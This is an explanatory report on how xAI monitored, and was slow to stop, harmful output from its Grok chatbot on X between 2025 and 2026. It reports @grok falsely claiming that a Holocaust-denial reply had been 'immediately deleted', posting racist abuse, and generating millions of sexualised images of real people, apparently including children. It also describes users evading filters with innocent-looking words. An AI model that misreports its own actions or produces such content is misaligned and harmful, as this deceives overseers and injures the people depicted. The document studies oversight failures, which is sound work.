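On Monday, November 17, 2025, @grok answered a question in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. It claimed in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities for disinfection against typhus (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*). The reply was still visible at 6 PM GMT on Wednesday, at least 42 hours later, and had a million views, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. The JC (2025) reported that it was up for three days.

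On Tuesday, @grok told a German-speaking user that the claim was a glitch and had been "immediately deleted", which was false. X offered no clarification of its own, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

A small team could easily miss one French reply among the huge number @grok posts, so the slow detection is weak evidence of a monitoring failure. The slow removal is stronger evidence, because xAI only had to delete one post that was already in the news. By Wednesday, the Auschwitz Memorial had flagged the post and Paris prosecutors had added it to an existing investigation of X.

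### Undressed photographs before December 2025

The most serious later incident had a long history. xAI gave @grok the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit users' photographs about a month later. These dates come from the fullest official account of the affair, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.)

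The first press report appeared on May 6, 2025, eight days before the "white genocide" episode. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed users replying to women's photos with "remove her clothes". @grok responded by posting an image of the woman in a bikini or lingerie (Maiberg, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*). After the article, Grok started answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

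The refusals either did not last or never covered every request. One person who worked with Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues of often seeing requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that the bot complied about 90 percent of the time. The widely viewed complaint on X came in June, after the refusals had begun.

X's safety teams had warned managers about possible illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One of the Post's sources said X's filters were poorly suited to the problem because they typically found child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, and a newly edited photo has no match. xAI had promised that people would cover this kind of gap in the automated systems.

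### Eleven days

On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. Misuse then spread, mainly through @grok. xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner that they became aware of the misuse on December 28 and began investigating that day. X also started its "crisis protocol" shortly after learning of concerns that people had raised publicly, so by the companies' own account, outsiders noticed the misuse first. The December 28 date is hard to reconcile with seven months of earlier complaints, unless the companies meant only the new surge.

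xAI said nothing publicly for days. One user claimed to have spent days alerting the company without a reply, and Belanger (2026), in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*, found no official acknowledgement by January 2. Many headlines reported that Grok had apologised for an image of two young girls, but a user had prompted that apology. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* criticised reporters for treating such text as though someone at xAI had taken responsibility.

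On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that @grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then through January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

X's safety account finally responded on January 3. It blamed the users who wrote the prompts, threatened to suspend them and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). On January 6, users could still get results with the prompt "put her in a transparent bikini" (Fortune, 2026). The same day, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

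X limited @grok's image generation to paying subscribers on January 8, or January 9 in some reports. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner that xAI also blocked @grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people on January 8, and extended the block to Grok's other versions on January 14. X did not publicly announce a ban on using @grok to put real people in bikinis until the week of January 14. After that, @grok would still dress women in leotards, and the app and website still made sexual images in private.

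The first effective restriction came 11 days after December 28, and the wider block came after 17 days. On July 8, by comparison, xAI had switched @grok off within a day of the faulty update. The Privacy Commissioner called the response to the later episode "insufficient and untimely", but in a privacy assessment updated in March 2026, X wrote that the episode "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The assessment did not describe the protocol.

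### How researchers counted the images

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. Using AI to help sort them, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to the full set, that is about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

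The 3 million figure is statistically solid, but the CCDH defined sexualized images broadly, counting people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions. It did not examine the prompts or original photos or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures may therefore have shown willing adults or people who don't exist.

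The figure for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging age.

Conger and colleagues used a different method and conservatively estimated that 41 percent of @grok's 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. They ran one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, and checked a selection by hand. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children.

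The problem was also well under way before Musk joined in. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Musk's posts seem to have greatly increased the number of such images, but a monitor could have spotted the trend days earlier.

### Do images count as "Grok's answers"?

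xAI's May 2025 promise to monitor Grok covers the photos @grok edits, because @grok posts them as public replies. @grok was already posting images when xAI made the promise, and 404 Media had already reported that users were asking it to undress people in photos, so xAI could have excluded images if it had wanted to.

The Privacy Commissioner rejected the companies' argument, made about who needed consent under privacy law, that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The same argument could also be used to say that the monitoring promise didn't cover the images, because each one was the user's work and not Grok's answer. But that would excuse far too much, since users also provoked many of @grok's posts on July 8.

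The promise's wording covers images that people made privately in the Grok app, but few users would want strangers reading their conversations. Grok's public replies are therefore a fairer basis for judging xAI.

### Noticing and stopping

The companies said they knew about the problem by December 28, so a failure to notice cannot explain the delay after that date. Technical difficulty does not explain all of it either. A filter that separates acceptable edits from abusive ones may well take two weeks to build, but restricting a feature to subscribers should not take that long, and xAI had shown in July that it could take @grok offline altogether. For 11 days, the people who could have restricted the feature or taken @grok offline either chose not to or could not agree to.

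Musk's behaviour makes it more likely that xAI's response was a choice. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) records that he asked Grok to put him in a bikini and replied "Perfect" to the result. Users also replied to one of his posts with complaints about the images of children. A monitor who reported the bikini trend would have been telling managers about something the owner was publicly enjoying.

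Grok was producing over 270,000 sexualised images a day, according to the CCDH's figures. Even fifty people on a rota could not have deleted them fast enough, so to be useful, monitors would have needed the authority to get the feature turned off. X's safety staff had warned managers for months without getting that done.

If a monitoring team existed, its failure to catch sexualised images of children is harder to excuse, because xAI's rules explicitly banned them and a monitor would not have needed to guess whether Musk approved. The companies also said that users were evading the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". People reading the replies could have caught this.

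Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true without contradicting the CCDH, which also counted images of children in swimwear and underwear. He added that when hostile prompts produce something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately", but xAI did not do so. He had also warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences", according to Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt. When Gizmodo asked xAI for comment, it replied "Legacy Media Lies".

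The Privacy Commissioner's findings are also relevant to whether the monitoring team existed. The companies listed the safeguards they had before the surge, including written policies, reporting tools, filters and content moderation. The published findings don't mention a round-the-clock team, though xAI would have had an obvious reason to tell the Commissioner about one if it already existed. The Commissioner recommended that the companies document "proactive" monitoring for sexualised images within six months, "and not only in response to an incident". xAI replied that it had started further proactive checks and updated its real-time monitoring.

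### Incidents since January 2026

The January restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images Grok produced but did not stop them. In February, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people even when users warned that the subjects had not consented. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still posting such images publicly, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

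In early March, users began asking @grok for "vulgar" comments. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 people, and posted racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. The trend had been growing for days when Sky News analysed Grok's replies on Sunday, March 8 (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*). Liverpool and Manchester United demanded that X remove the posts.

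X responded faster this time, acting about a day after national coverage, though outsiders had again raised the alarm. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that an X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told British MPs on Monday that the company had "actioned those posts" and that engineers were investigating. According to DIGIT, Sky News also saw some later requests for vulgar comments go unanswered, which suggests that xAI had restricted them.

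A milder fault in August affected Grok's website but not @grok. On the morning of Wednesday, August 19, users noticed that Grok was giving them gibberish. On Thursday morning, the Grok account called it a rare temporary glitch and pointed to xAI's official status page, which still showed no incidents, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The fault seems to have affected few people, and TechCrunch could not reproduce it.

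Lawsuits have raised new allegations about the images. One complaint alleges that a man used Grok to make 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter, that Grok flagged nothing, and that police uncovered it (Ars Technica, *Lawsuit*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images in November 2026 (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). New Mexico followed around December 1 with a suit alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff (Vikram, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims, but the cases could produce internal records of who was watching Grok and what they told their managers.

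| Incident | Start | Who noticed first, on public evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 searches for Musk's views | By July 12, 2025 | Users | Prompt fix announced by July 15 |
| French Holocaust post | November 17, 2025 | X users | Post stayed up at least 42 hours |
| Sexualised images | May 2025, with a surge in late December | A Bellingcat researcher in May, the public in December | First effective limit on January 8, 2026, 11 days after the companies say they knew |
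| "Vulgar" posts | Early March 2026 | Users and Sky News | X said on March 9 that it had acted |
| Gibberish on Grok's website | August 19, 2026 | Users | Reply from the Grok account on August 20, with no announced fix |
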